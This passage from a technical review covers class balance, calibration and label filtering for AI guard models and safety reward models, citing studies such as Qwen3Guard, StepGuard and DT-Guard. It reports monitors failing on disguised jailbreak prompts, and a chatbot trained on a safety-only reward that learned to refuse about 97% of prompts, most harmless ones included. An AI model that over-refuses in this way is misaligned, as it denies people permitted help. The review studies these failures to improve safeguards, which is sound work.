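| OpenAI's moderation set | 31% | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| Aegis | 65% | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 100.0 | 99.2 |

Changing the setting shifts the score by more than 12 points on each of the first three sets, raising it on some and lowering it on others. The Qwen team attributes this to policy, since the people who labelled Aegis applied a stricter standard for harm than those who labelled ToxicChat.

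The difference in the share of harmful prompts could also produce this pattern by itself. Suppose strict mode catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 15% of safe ones, while loose mode catches 80% and flags 4%. If 13% of prompts are harmful, F1 is 64 in strict mode and 77 in loose mode. If 65% are harmful, F1 is 94 in strict mode and 88 in loose mode. The ranking reverses even though the policy and each mode's error rates stay the same. Strict mode's good result on Aegis is therefore a reason to choose it only if most of an operator's own traffic is harmful.

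The choice between strict and loose mode can matter even more in other languages. On the English prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual prompt set, the same model scored 91.6 in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode. Across 30 less common languages, it averaged 79.8 in strict mode and 40.7 in loose mode. The model may be less certain in these languages and put more of the harmful prompts in the middle category.

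On ToxicChat, a version trained with only two labels scored 71.1, while a three-label version in loose mode scored 80.9. On Aegis, the two-label version scored 86.1, while the three-label version in strict mode scored 90.9. The third label helped, but the two-label version had a fixed threshold, and adjusting it for each test set might have brought much of the same gain.

The team's headline averages also use whichever mode scored better on each test set. This gives the 4-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 89.3 on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, its strongest competitor. Its average would be 85.6 in strict mode alone or 86.2 in loose mode alone, both below PolyGuard's.

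### DT-Guard's mix

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they chose their training data. They collected about 1.92 million examples from sources such as collections of jailbreak attacks and datasets of toxic text. A language model, GLM-5.1, then labelled every example again. They kept an example if the new label matched the original. Otherwise, the model labelled it three more times. If those three labels disagreed with each other, the example was marked "borderline". If all three supported the new label, a human expert decided whether to accept it.

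This left 1.12 million examples, or 58% of the original data. The team then cut the set to 811,897 examples, or 42% of the original, to get a ratio of about 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline. The team wanted enough unsafe examples to learn from, enough safe ones to limit refusals of harmless requests, and some borderline ones to teach the model about ambiguity. These reasons support including all three kinds, but they don't show that 5.5 to 4 works better than, say, 7 to 3.

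If the examples otherwise resembled traffic with a 1% base rate, training at this ratio would multiply the predicted odds of harm by about 70. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag every message with a true probability of harm above about 1.4%.

The team also balanced the unsafe examples across nine types of harm, so that common types such as prejudice would not vastly outnumber rare ones such as politically sensitive content. This can shift scores more for some harms than for others. Suppose balancing keeps all the unsafe political examples but only 40% of those about prejudice, and treats safe examples on both subjects alike. By the selection formula, the odds of harm for political content are then multiplied by a factor 2.5 times as large as the factor for prejudice. A single threshold would be stricter on political content, even if nobody had decided that it was worse. Setting a separate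 threshold for each harm would avoid this.

The label check may also have removed useful examples, because the team dropped any example for which the expert rejected GLM-5.1's new label. If the original label was right, the team lost an example that a strong language model had got wrong four times. Such examples are probably among the most valuable for training.

DT-Guard's developers tested seven versions of their model, varying the labels for users' intentions, the use of written reasoning in training, and the treatment of difficult examples. All seven used the same class ratio, so the tests can't show how much the ratio contributed to the final F1 of 0.878.

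Tolerance settings also complicate the comparison with Qwen3Guard. DT-Guard has an average F1 of 0.886 on ten sets of prompts, compared with 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. DT-Guard's developers say they used Qwen3Guard's better mode on each set, but two of the scores they give for it are lower than even the strict-mode scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, by about 7 points on ToxicChat and very slightly on OpenAI's moderation set. With the report's loose-mode scores, Qwen3Guard's average would be about 0.885, almost the same as DT-Guard's. This correction is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of ToxicChat.

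### Experiments that vary the ratio

Comparing guard models trained on different datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the safe-to-unsafe ratio. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes training the same base model separately on three datasets. On ToxicChat's test prompts, F1 was 83.7 after training on ToxicChat, but 70.4 and 69.3 after training on the other two. The datasets differ in policy and style as well as class proportions, and any of these could explain the gap. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, found that guard models make very different trade-offs between recognising safe content and catching unsafe content, but these models also differ in many ways.

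An older comparison kept the datasets fixed. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on eight English datasets, in which the commonest class was between 6.5 and 20.3 times as large as the rarest. They tried ten established remedies and two of their own. One of the ten was focal loss, which reduces the training loss on examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. These are the average results for some of the methods, using macro F1, which gives every class equal weight:

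| Method | Average macro F1 | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.02 | – |
| Random oversampling | 74.64 | 7 of 8 |
| Focal loss | 74.51 | 7 of 8 |
| Random undersampling | 74.20 | 3 of 8 |
| Class weighting | 74.12 | 4 of 8 |
| Moving the threshold | 73.82 | 3 of 8 |

The best average gain was 0.6 points. On several datasets, changing only the random seed shifted results by more than that. Full balancing was rarely best. Oversampling until the classes were equal made the model overfit, and undersampling that far discarded too much data. The best ratio was usually around half the original. For example, a dataset with 13 safe posts for each hateful one worked best at about 7.5 to 1.

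Moving the threshold did poorly, but it might have done as well as tuned oversampling if it had been tuned too. Zhang and colleagues tuned the other methods on validation data, for example by trying several ratios. For the threshold, they only divided each class's probability by its share of the training data, which has the same effect as full balancing. They also did not measure calibration, which focal loss can harm because the score that minimises focal loss is not the true probability.

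They also made three other versions of a dataset of 5,000 online comments. Two were larger, with 20,000 and 40,000 comments, and the third had 5,000 comments but a higher share of toxic ones. Without any correction, macro F1 rose from 76.0 to 79.2 in both larger versions and to 79.0 in the less imbalanced one. The less imbalanced version probably also had more toxic comments in its test set, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, so the similar scores may not mean that a better ratio helps as much as four times the data.

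A newer experiment comes closer to isolating the ratio in a guard model. StepGuard checks the actions of AI agents, such as sending a message or changing a file, before the agents carry them out. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, first fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 3,000 examples. It caught most unsafe cases but also flagged many safe ones. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, and compared several ways of making it less strict:

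| Training | Safe cases passed | Unsafe cases caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| Fixed class weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Adaptive class weights | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.2% |

Compared with plain reinforcement learning, training on 70% safe examples made the guard pass 9 percentage points more of the safe cases and catch 12 points fewer of the unsafe ones. Accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the ratio mainly moves the decision threshold. Weighting safe examples three times as heavily as unsafe ones had nearly the same effect.

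Adaptive weighting gives more weight to whichever class the model currently gets wrong more often. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only 0.6 points higher than plain reinforcement learning's, so it also mostly traded one kind of error for the other. That trade could still be worthwhile. When StepGuard protected a working agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, adaptive weighting raised performance on harmless tasks from 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. The comparison did not test whether changing the plain model's threshold, which requires no retraining, might have achieved the same result.

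A guard's strictness depends on more than the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Zheng and colleagues generated their data in groups of one unsafe sequence of actions and three safe ones, yet the first model flagged 31% of safe cases. The 3,000 examples may have had a different ratio, but their content probably mattered too.

### Calibration of guard models

The 2024 calibration study by Liu and colleagues found that most guard models were overconfident on ordinary benchmarks and that their calibration was worse under attack. On prompts disguised to get past safeguards, the expected calibration error (ECE) of six models ranged from 35% to 69%. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was still 35%, the lowest of the six, so a high F1 does not guarantee that a model's scores are usable as probabilities.

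The study also tried three corrections. One was temperature scaling, the method Hu used, which divides the log-odds by a constant. When the researchers fitted the constant on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, average ECE fell by at most about 3 percentage points, and for some models it rose. Hu's improvements were much larger, possibly because Hu fitted the constant on data more like the test data. No constant can correct for the class ratio. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by any constant is still zero, so the score stays at 0.5 even if the true probability is 1%.

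Contextual calibration uses the model's score on a blank input as a baseline. It helped most models on prompts but raised one model's average expected calibration error (ECE) on answers from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Batch calibration divides the probability of each label by its average over a batch of inputs, which pushes the model towards using both labels equally often. This fails when the classes are very unequal in size. On two test sets that contain only harmful prompts, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard 3 from 7.6% to 24.9% and from 8.8% to 23.3%. On traffic that is 99% safe, it would probably score too many safe messages as harmful.

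Newer guard models are still overconfident. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (*Safety Reconstructed*, 2026) tested 12 existing models and one of their own, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard ranked content best, with an average PR-AUC of 94.1, but its expected calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard.

LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe. The difference is its score:

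score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

By Bayes' rule, with π for the base rate,

log-odds of harm = score + log(π / (1 − π))

In LLaDA-Guard, the base rate is a separate term. The developers trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and set this term to zero, but an operator with a base rate of 1% could set it to −4.6 without retraining. This is the prior correction again, and it depends on the score being accurate. LLaDA-Guard is well calibrated on benchmarks, but many of them are close to half harmful, so this doesn't show that the score would be accurate on real traffic.

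Lek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, partly because developers often don't know the real class ratio. This put Qwen3Guard at a disadvantage. On ToxicChat, its 8-billion-parameter version had a higher PR-AUC than LLaDA-Guard (89.8 against 84.5) but a lower F1 (68.9 against 77.6). The Qwen team had measured an F1 of 82.8 for the same model in loose mode. An operator who can label a random sample of traffic can choose a threshold other than the default.

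Developers can also train for calibration directly. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a model that uses the first 5 to 20 tokens of an answer to estimate the risk that the answer will be unsafe, so that an operator can stop it early. The paper evaluates the model on how closely its estimates match target probabilities, using ECE and the Brier score, and not only on its verdicts.

### Which results from tabular data carry over

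Fine-tuned language models shift in the same direction. Qwen3Guard and StepGuard both became more permissive when trained on a larger share of safe examples. As in the clinical studies, changing the proportions for StepGuard mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another, and had about the same effect as weighting the classes. The gains from rebalancing BERT were also small.

None of these experiments measured calibration before and after changing the ratio, so the size of the shift remains untested. Doubling the share of safe examples might move a guard model's log-odds by 0.7, as it should for logistic regression, or by much less, as oversampling did for some of the flexible medical models. Guard models usually train for only a few passes over the data, which should preserve the effect of the ratio. But a large model may fit the clear examples so well that the ratio affects only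 borderline ones. The Qwen team's observation is consistent with either possibility.

It is also unclear whether the prior correction works for guard models, and whether changing the ratio affects how they rank examples. A developer could test both by fine-tuning the same base model three times on the same examples, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 on the safe ones, and scoring one random sample of traffic with each version. If the formula holds, the calibration intercept will rise by about 0.7 each time the weight doubles, and ROC-AUC will stay the same.

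## Preparing preference data for reward models

Reward models learn from preference pairs instead of single labels. In each pair, the answer the annotator picked is the winner and the other is the loser. A language model later trains on the reward model's scores, so a mistake in preparing the pairs can change how the language model behaves.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models that output a single number use the Bradley-Terry model, according to Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that

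P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The gap between two scores is the log-odds that one answer beats the other. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer wins 88% of the time.

When a reward model is trained on preference pairs, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so pairs alone can't teach the model where "safe" ends. If both answers in a pair give bomb instructions, the model learns which is less bad but not that both are unacceptable. A developer who wants to block answers below a certain score needs answers individually labelled as acceptable or unacceptable to choose the threshold.

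Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the same loss. The score of an answer becomes

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Since the loss is the same, filtering the pairs changes the preferences that DPO learns in the same way, and much of the evidence on filtering comes from DPO.

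### What can be rare in preference data

Preference pairs don't have a rare class in the way that a set of messages does, because each label records only whether the first or second answer won. If a refusal is listed first and wins, the label is "first". Swapping the two answers changes the label to "second" without changing the pair's meaning. Shuffling the order therefore gives about half of each label, however rare harm is in the data.

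What can be rare is a type of pair. A dataset may contain few pairs in which both answers are harmful, or few in which the question is innocent and refusing is wrong. Changing how often a type appears is different from filtering by which answer won, as the selection formula shows. Let k_a be the probability that preparation keeps a pair if a wins, and k_b the probability if b wins. Then

gap in the training data = true gap + log(k_a / k_b)

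If a team copies every pair of a certain type ten times, the probabilities of the two possible preferences change by the same factor, so the true reward gap stays the same. A flexible model with enough data would still learn the same preferences. But if the team drops half the pairs in which a compliant answer beat a refusal, the reward gap in favour of refusing rises by log 2, or about 0.69.

Copying pairs still matters when a model can't fit every type of question well. Suppose refusals win 95% of the comparisons on dangerous questions and 5% on innocent ones, and a simple reward model gives refusing the same score whatever the question. With equal numbers of both types, refusals win half the time, and the model learns a gap of zero between the scores for refusing and answering. If 90% of the pairs involve dangerous questions, refusals win 86% of the time, and the model learns a gap of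 1.8 in favour of refusing, even on innocent questions. A model that could score refusals separately for each type would learn gaps of 2.9 on dangerous questions and −2.9 on innocent ones from either mix. Real reward models lie between these two, and are probably closest to the simple one on the types with the fewest pairs.

### Combining votes

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer a refusal to a certain kind of borderline answer. The true gap is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. If three annotators vote independently on each pair and the team keeps only the majority's choice, the refusal wins with probability

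0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and the gap becomes 1.29. Other ways of using the votes give other gaps:

| Use of the votes | Pairs kept | Refusal wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts separately | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

The majority vote of three stretches every gap by a factor of between 1.5 and 2, so it usually preserves the order of the answers, but the size of the gap matters when a developer adds scores together. Suppose a separate helpfulness model favours the borderline answer by 1.0. With the true safety gap of 0.85, the borderline answer has the higher total. Majority voting widens the safety gap to more than 1.0, so the refusal has the higher total even though the voters' opinions are the same.

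To keep the true gap, a team can store the share q of votes for answer a and train on

loss = −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

This loss is lowest when σ(gap) = q. It differs from majority voting only when annotators disagree about the same pair. If all annotators prefer the refusal on 70% of the pairs and all prefer the other answer on the rest, both methods give the true gap of 0.85.

Ties raise a similar problem. Suppose 42% of annotators prefer the refusal, 18% prefer the other answer and 40% call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives the refusal 70% of the votes and a reward gap of 0.85. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives it 62% and a gap of 0.49. Dropping ties therefore teaches the model a stronger preference than the annotators had.

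### Keeping only pairs with a safe winner

The strictest safety filter keeps a pair only if the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applied this filter to two widely used public datasets, with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer. The filter kept 6,962 of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF (16%) and 3,969 of 49,388 from HH-RLHF (8%).

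In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the safer of the two and is often harmful itself. In HH-RLHF, annotators often chose the more helpful answer, which was sometimes the less safe one. For example, when a user asked for a senator's home address, annotators preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal.

Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but their own figures imply that this is very rare. They report how many winners are harmful, how many losers are safe and how many pairs survive, which is enough to work out all four types:

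| Winner and loser | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe winner, harmful loser (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both harmful | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Harmful winner, safe loser | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Nearly all the deleted pairs had two harmful answers or two safe ones. Their labels may well have been right, but the pairs did not compare a safe answer with an unsafe one.

The filter affects these types of pair differently. Where one answer is safe and the other harmful, it keeps only the pairs in which the safe answer won. In HH-RLHF, the safe answer won about 81% of such pairs before filtering, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.5. After filtering, it wins all of them, and the ideal gap is infinite. A developer may want this if the policy is that a safe answer should always beat a harmful one. Swapping the winner and loser in the pairs that the harmful answer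 won would serve that policy just as well and keep about 900 pairs (1.8% of all pairs), although a person should check them first in case the judge was wrong.

Deleting pairs in which both answers are harmful selects by content, so it doesn't distort the remaining preferences. But it leaves the reward model with no training examples that compare harmful answers. That could matter early in training or under attack, when every answer the language model produces may be harmful and the reward model has to score the least harmful one highest. The case for the filter is stronger with DPO, which trains the language model itself to favour the winning answer over the losing one, even when both are harmful.

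Deleting pairs with two safe answers can also teach a model to favour refusals everywhere, because doing so fits the data if every winner is safe, every loser is harmful and most safe answers are refusals. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary DPO on the filtered pairs to train three language models whose built-in safeguards had been removed. The models refused at most 1.6% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the problem didn't appear. Their average share of harmful answers on three safety benchmarks fell from about 85% to 23.5%.

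Kumar and colleagues did not train on the unfiltered pairs, so those results show that filtered pairs can work, but not that filtering helped. They repeated the experiment on a dataset four times as large, built from BeaverTails by pairing safe answers with harmful ones to the same prompt. Ordinary DPO did much worse on it. One model gave harmful answers to 72% of the benchmark prompts, compared with 24% after training on the smaller set, and another to 59%, compared with 33%. The researchers suspect that noisier labels were the cause. The larger set also had only 4,617 different prompts, with almost ten pairs for each, so it was less varied than its size suggests.

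The judge, GPT-4o-mini, makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing its labels, and they found 13 of the 100 answers it had labelled safe to be harmful. If its error rate was the same on the training data, about one in eight of the "safe" winners would be harmful. GPT-4o-mini also scored the finished models, so neither the filter nor the test would detect a kind of harm that it consistently misses.

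After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful answers more often in rare categories of harm. The rate was 29.7% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% for the others. It was 36% for fraud, which made up 2.5% of the prompts, and 7% for hate and violence, which made up 27%. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, since the models gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, which was even rarer than fraud.

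Kumar and colleagues kept the same mix of pairs but sorted them by whether the starting model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer or the harmful one, and trained on the easy pairs first. After each of three stages, the newly trained model replaced the starting model in the DPO formula. The harmful answer rate fell to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the others. A team considering deleting hard pairs might therefore first try moving them to the end of training.

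### When the same rule backfired

A similar filter did serious damage in Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. Their method, PreSa, learns to control simulated robots and vehicles from recorded behaviour. For each pair of short recordings it gets a preference and two safety labels. The researchers then removed every pair with an unsafe winner and trained again on eight tasks:

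| Average over eight tasks | All pairs | Safe winners only |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (higher is better) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Safety cost (safe below 1) | 0.81 | 1.77 |

After filtering, the method no longer learned to behave safely on some tasks, though the average cost makes the failure look general. Cost was below 1 on five of the eight tasks, compared with seven before filtering. On two tasks with a rolling ball, it rose from under 0.1 to more than 5. Reward fell on all eight, and several of the "safe" controllers earned almost none, probably because they hardly attempted the task.

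Having less data doesn't seem to explain the drop in reward. When Gong and colleagues trained on 500 pairs instead of 10,000, without this filter, average reward was 0.43. The choice of pairs to remove evidently mattered more than the number removed. They conclude that even unsafe recordings contain necessary information about reward. It is less clear why the cost rose so sharply on three tasks.

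This doesn't contradict the results from chat data, because the preferences measured different things. In these simulations, the winner was the recording with more reward, and safety was labeled separately. A fast car that hit an obstacle could correctly beat a slow one that didn't, so deleting that pair removed correct information about speed. In a chat dataset where "better" is supposed to include "safer", a preference for a harmful response over a safe one is more likely to be an error.

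Before filtering, a team needs to know what question its annotators answered. If they judged only helpfulness, the team can keep harmful responses that annotators preferred in the helpfulness data and train a separate safety model, instead of using one label for both. Gong and colleagues tested this idea with human feedback on two driving tasks. Training on separate judgments of progress and safety led to safe driving in 85% of test runs, compared with 77% for a different method trained on one overall preference. This is weak evidence, because with about 30 runs per task for each method, the difference is only about five runs.

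### Small margins

Some teams also remove pairs whose answers are too similar in safety. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a short learned prefix that makes an existing language model behave more like a safer one. The safer model's answer was always the winner and the original model's answer the loser. With S for an answer's risk score, they kept a pair only if

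|S(loser) − S(winner)| > minimum margin

S(winner) < maximum risk

The first rule removes pairs that barely differ in safety, because they can give weak or misleading signals. The second prevents the model from learning to prefer one harmful answer because another is worse. Arif and colleagues consider this filtering essential for stable training.

The first rule uses the absolute difference in risk, so it can keep a pair in which the winner is the riskier answer. For example, with a minimum margin of 0.2 and a maximum risk of 0.4, a winner with a risk of 0.3 and a loser with a risk of 0.05 would pass both tests. Removing the absolute value signs fixes this.

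Filtering pairs by a content-based margin has a different effect from filtering them by a vote-based margin. Arif and colleagues' risk scores depend only on the answers, so their filter removes close comparisons without changing the labels of the rest. The model then has no training examples that show how to rank answers that differ only slightly. Removing pairs with close votes also exaggerates the preferences that remain, as in the example with three unanimous annotators.

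### Wrong predictions and easy pairs

Another approach is to let models decide which examples are worth keeping. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, built reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They started with 20,000 examples, including pairs and single answers, and had the large model DeepSeek-R1 explain and score each one. They then filtered twice:

1. They dropped examples where DeepSeek-R1's verdict differed from the label, which left about 14,000. The explanations were going to be training data, and an explanation that argues for the wrong verdict would teach bad reasoning.
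2. They dropped examples that a small model, Qwen3-4B, got right five times out of five without reasoning. This left about 4,000. Examples that are already easy have little to teach.

The first filter, like the loss-based filters for single messages, can't separate wrong labels from hard examples, so it probably removed many of both.

The second filter selects by label, so by itself it could reverse a preference. Suppose annotators prefer the refusal in 95 of 100 similar pairs, and the small model always picks the refusal. The filter drops those 95 pairs as too easy and keeps the five in which the refusal lost. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn that refusing is wrong. In R3, the first filter prevents this if DeepSeek-R1 also prefers the refusal, because it has already removed the five exceptions and no pairs of this kind remain. A team that uses only the second filter loses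 that protection.

The easy examples added little to the model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of roughly 3,000 pairs with known winners. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 89.3 when trained on only the 4,000 hard examples and 90.2 when trained the same way on all 14,000. These scores are averages over chat, safety and reasoning, so the loss in one of them could be larger.

### Removing pairs by their safety content

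In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's internal activity to decide which preference pairs to discard. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one idea. From 16,384 features, they picked 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. Some responded to safe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and others to harmful content.

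For each answer, the researchers subtracted the activity of the harmful features from that of the safe ones and divided by the answer's length. A pair's score was the winner's result minus the loser's. They removed the pairs with the lowest scores, trained new reward models and measured the share of RewardBench's safety pairs that each ranked correctly:

| Pairs removed | 1B, lowest scores | 1B, random | 3B, lowest scores | 3B, random |
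|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| 4% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 94.3% |
| 6% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 95.6% | 94.7% |

Targeted removal beat random removal every time, including at 8% and 10%, but the gains were modest. With random removal, the smaller model's score varied between 91.2% and 93.0%, so the exact percentage that worked best could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues think larger cuts helped less because they began to remove rare boundary cases that the model needed.

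The filter would be especially likely to misjudge pairs in which a useful answer beats a needless refusal of a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The rejected response activates the refusal features and the preferred one doesn't, so the pair gets a very low score. The filter would treat it as noise, although such pairs teach a model not to refuse too much. A team using this method should count how many of the discarded pairs have harmless prompts.

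The researchers also used their scores to deliberately corrupt the data, reversing the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, or about 500 pairs. The smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, and the larger one's from 94.9% to 86.9%. Reversing the same number at random had almost no effect. Performance on ordinary chat stayed about the same in both cases. A few hundred errors of one kind can therefore matter far more than the same number scattered across the data, and a random audit of labels could easily miss them.

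### How public reward models mix safety pairs

The public models are trained on very different data. Shi and colleagues used only safety datasets. R3's training data came from 45 sources covering chat, reasoning and classification, with a manual quota for each dataset. Within each dataset, the researchers grouped examples by meaning and chose ones that were typical of their group but unlike those already chosen. When they sampled at random instead, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 90.2 to 86.6 on RewardBench and from 83.5 to 77.0 on RM-Bench, a benchmark that also tests whether style misleads a reward model.

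Training on a good general mix of data doesn't guarantee that a reward model improves on safety. Training on R3's 14,000 examples raised Qwen3-14B's mathematics score on RM-Bench from 88.0 to 93.8 but lowered its safety score from 91.0 to 89.5. Its safety score on RewardBench rose slightly, from 87.7 to 88.4. Smaller versions of Qwen3 improved on both safety tests. Qwen3-14B was the strongest starting model, so it may have had little left to learn about safety from a broad mix. The two benchmarks may also treat borderline cases differently.

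Jian and colleagues used the same preference pairs, mainly from the public Skywork data, to train Bradley-Terry reward models and reward models that write out their judgments. The two types scored almost the same on RewardBench's safety pairs, at 87.4% and 87.2% for the 8-billion-parameter versions and 87.6% and 87.8% for the 14-billion-parameter ones. But on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where a superficial preference leads to the wrong answer, the Bradley-Terry models scored 56%, worse than the same language models before this training, while the others scored 73% or more.

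None of these studies varied only the share of safety pairs, or only the share of pairs in which refusing is wrong, so the best mix is still a matter of judgment. A developer could test this by training reward models on the same number of pairs, with needless refusals making up, say, 1%, 5% and 20% of the rejected responses, and scoring each model separately on dangerous and innocent prompts.

### How later training amplifies errors

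A reward model can do much more damage than a classifier with the same error rate, because training pushes the language model towards the answers that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake.

The usual training objective rewards high scores but penalises moving away from the starting model. At its theoretical optimum, the new share of each kind of answer to a prompt is proportional to

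old share × e^(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers have a harmful style that the reward model overrates by 1 point, and all other answers have equal scores. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of that style by e^10, or about 22,000. It then makes up 96% of the answers. A test set with the original mix of answers would contain almost none of them, so the reward model could look nearly perfect before training began.

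The formula also exaggerates preferences that the reward model has learned correctly. If refusing and answering start out equally likely, the true gap of 0.85 from the example with 70% agreement leads to a refusal 70% of the time with β = 1, but 99.98% of the time with β = 0.1. Majority voting widens the gap to 1.29, which raises the refusal rate to 78% even with β = 1. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, so these figures are upper limits.

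A guard model can cause the same problem when developers use it as a reward model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team trained a chatbot, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The team also tried a hybrid reward. This gave −10 or less for an unsafe response, −5 or less for a refusal, and a helpfulness score from another model for everything else. These are the results without written reasoning, as judged by other models:

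| Training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard model's verdict only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The first reward worked as designed, and the chatbot learned to refuse nearly every prompt. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate was calculated over all 2,210 prompts, the chatbot refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%.

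This could happen even if Qwen3Guard made no mistakes, because a refusal is safe. The reward could not mark a refusal as wrong, and the training prompts all came from harmful categories, so the chatbot never trained on an innocent question where refusing would have been a poor choice. A preference dataset with no comparisons in which refusal is the worse response would have the same effect.

The team also had the chatbot answer each training prompt eight times and dropped the prompt if the answers were all safe or all unsafe, since identical rewards give the training method nothing to compare. This saves computing time, but it also removes many of the prompts on which the chatbot is weakest. If only 5% of its answers to a prompt are safe, all eight will be unsafe about 66% of the time. A team could retry such prompts later, once the chatbot has improved enough to answer some of them safely.

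The hybrid reward fixed the excessive refusals by penalizing them. If an acceptable answer earns 0, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing as long as the chance of an unsafe verdict is below 50%. That threshold is lenient for questions about weapons, and the same numbers apply to every kind of harm. This may partly explain why Qwen3-235B still judged 13.5% of the responses unsafe. A developer who considers a harmful answer 99 times as bad as a needless refusal would need penalties in that proportion, and a guard model accurate enough to keep the chatbot from refusing everything again.

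## Splitting, testing and comparing pipelines

Preprocessing can distort the test results as well as the classifier. A team should therefore set its test data aside before filling in missing values, filtering or resampling. If it splits the data afterwards, information from the test data can reach the training data. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes a classifier look better in testing than it will be in use.

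How much preprocessing before the split distorts test results depends on the step. Suppose a team fills in missing email ages with the mean of all 100,000 accounts and then sets aside 20,000 accounts for testing. The leak is small because the test accounts affect the mean only slightly. It is far larger if the team uses the "abusive" label to guess the missing values, because the test accounts' features then contain information about their labels. A filter that drops high-loss examples before the split removes the hardest cases from the test set.

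A safe order has four steps:

1. Group examples that share an origin, such as copies, paraphrases and answers to one prompt.
2. Put each whole group in either the training data or the test data.
3. Calculate imputation values, filter and resample using the training data alone.
4. Fill gaps in the test data with the values from step 3, but don't filter or resample the test data.

The test data need imputation because the data the classifier receives in use will also have missing values. Hard cases should stay in the test data because no one will remove them in use. In cross-validation, a team trains the classifier several times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and has to repeat steps 3 and 4 in every round.

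### Oversampling before the split

Suppose a team copies 1,000 harmful messages until each appears 99 times, then puts a random 20% of the balanced data in the test set. Each harmful test message will have about 78 identical copies in the training data, so a classifier can score well by memorising them.

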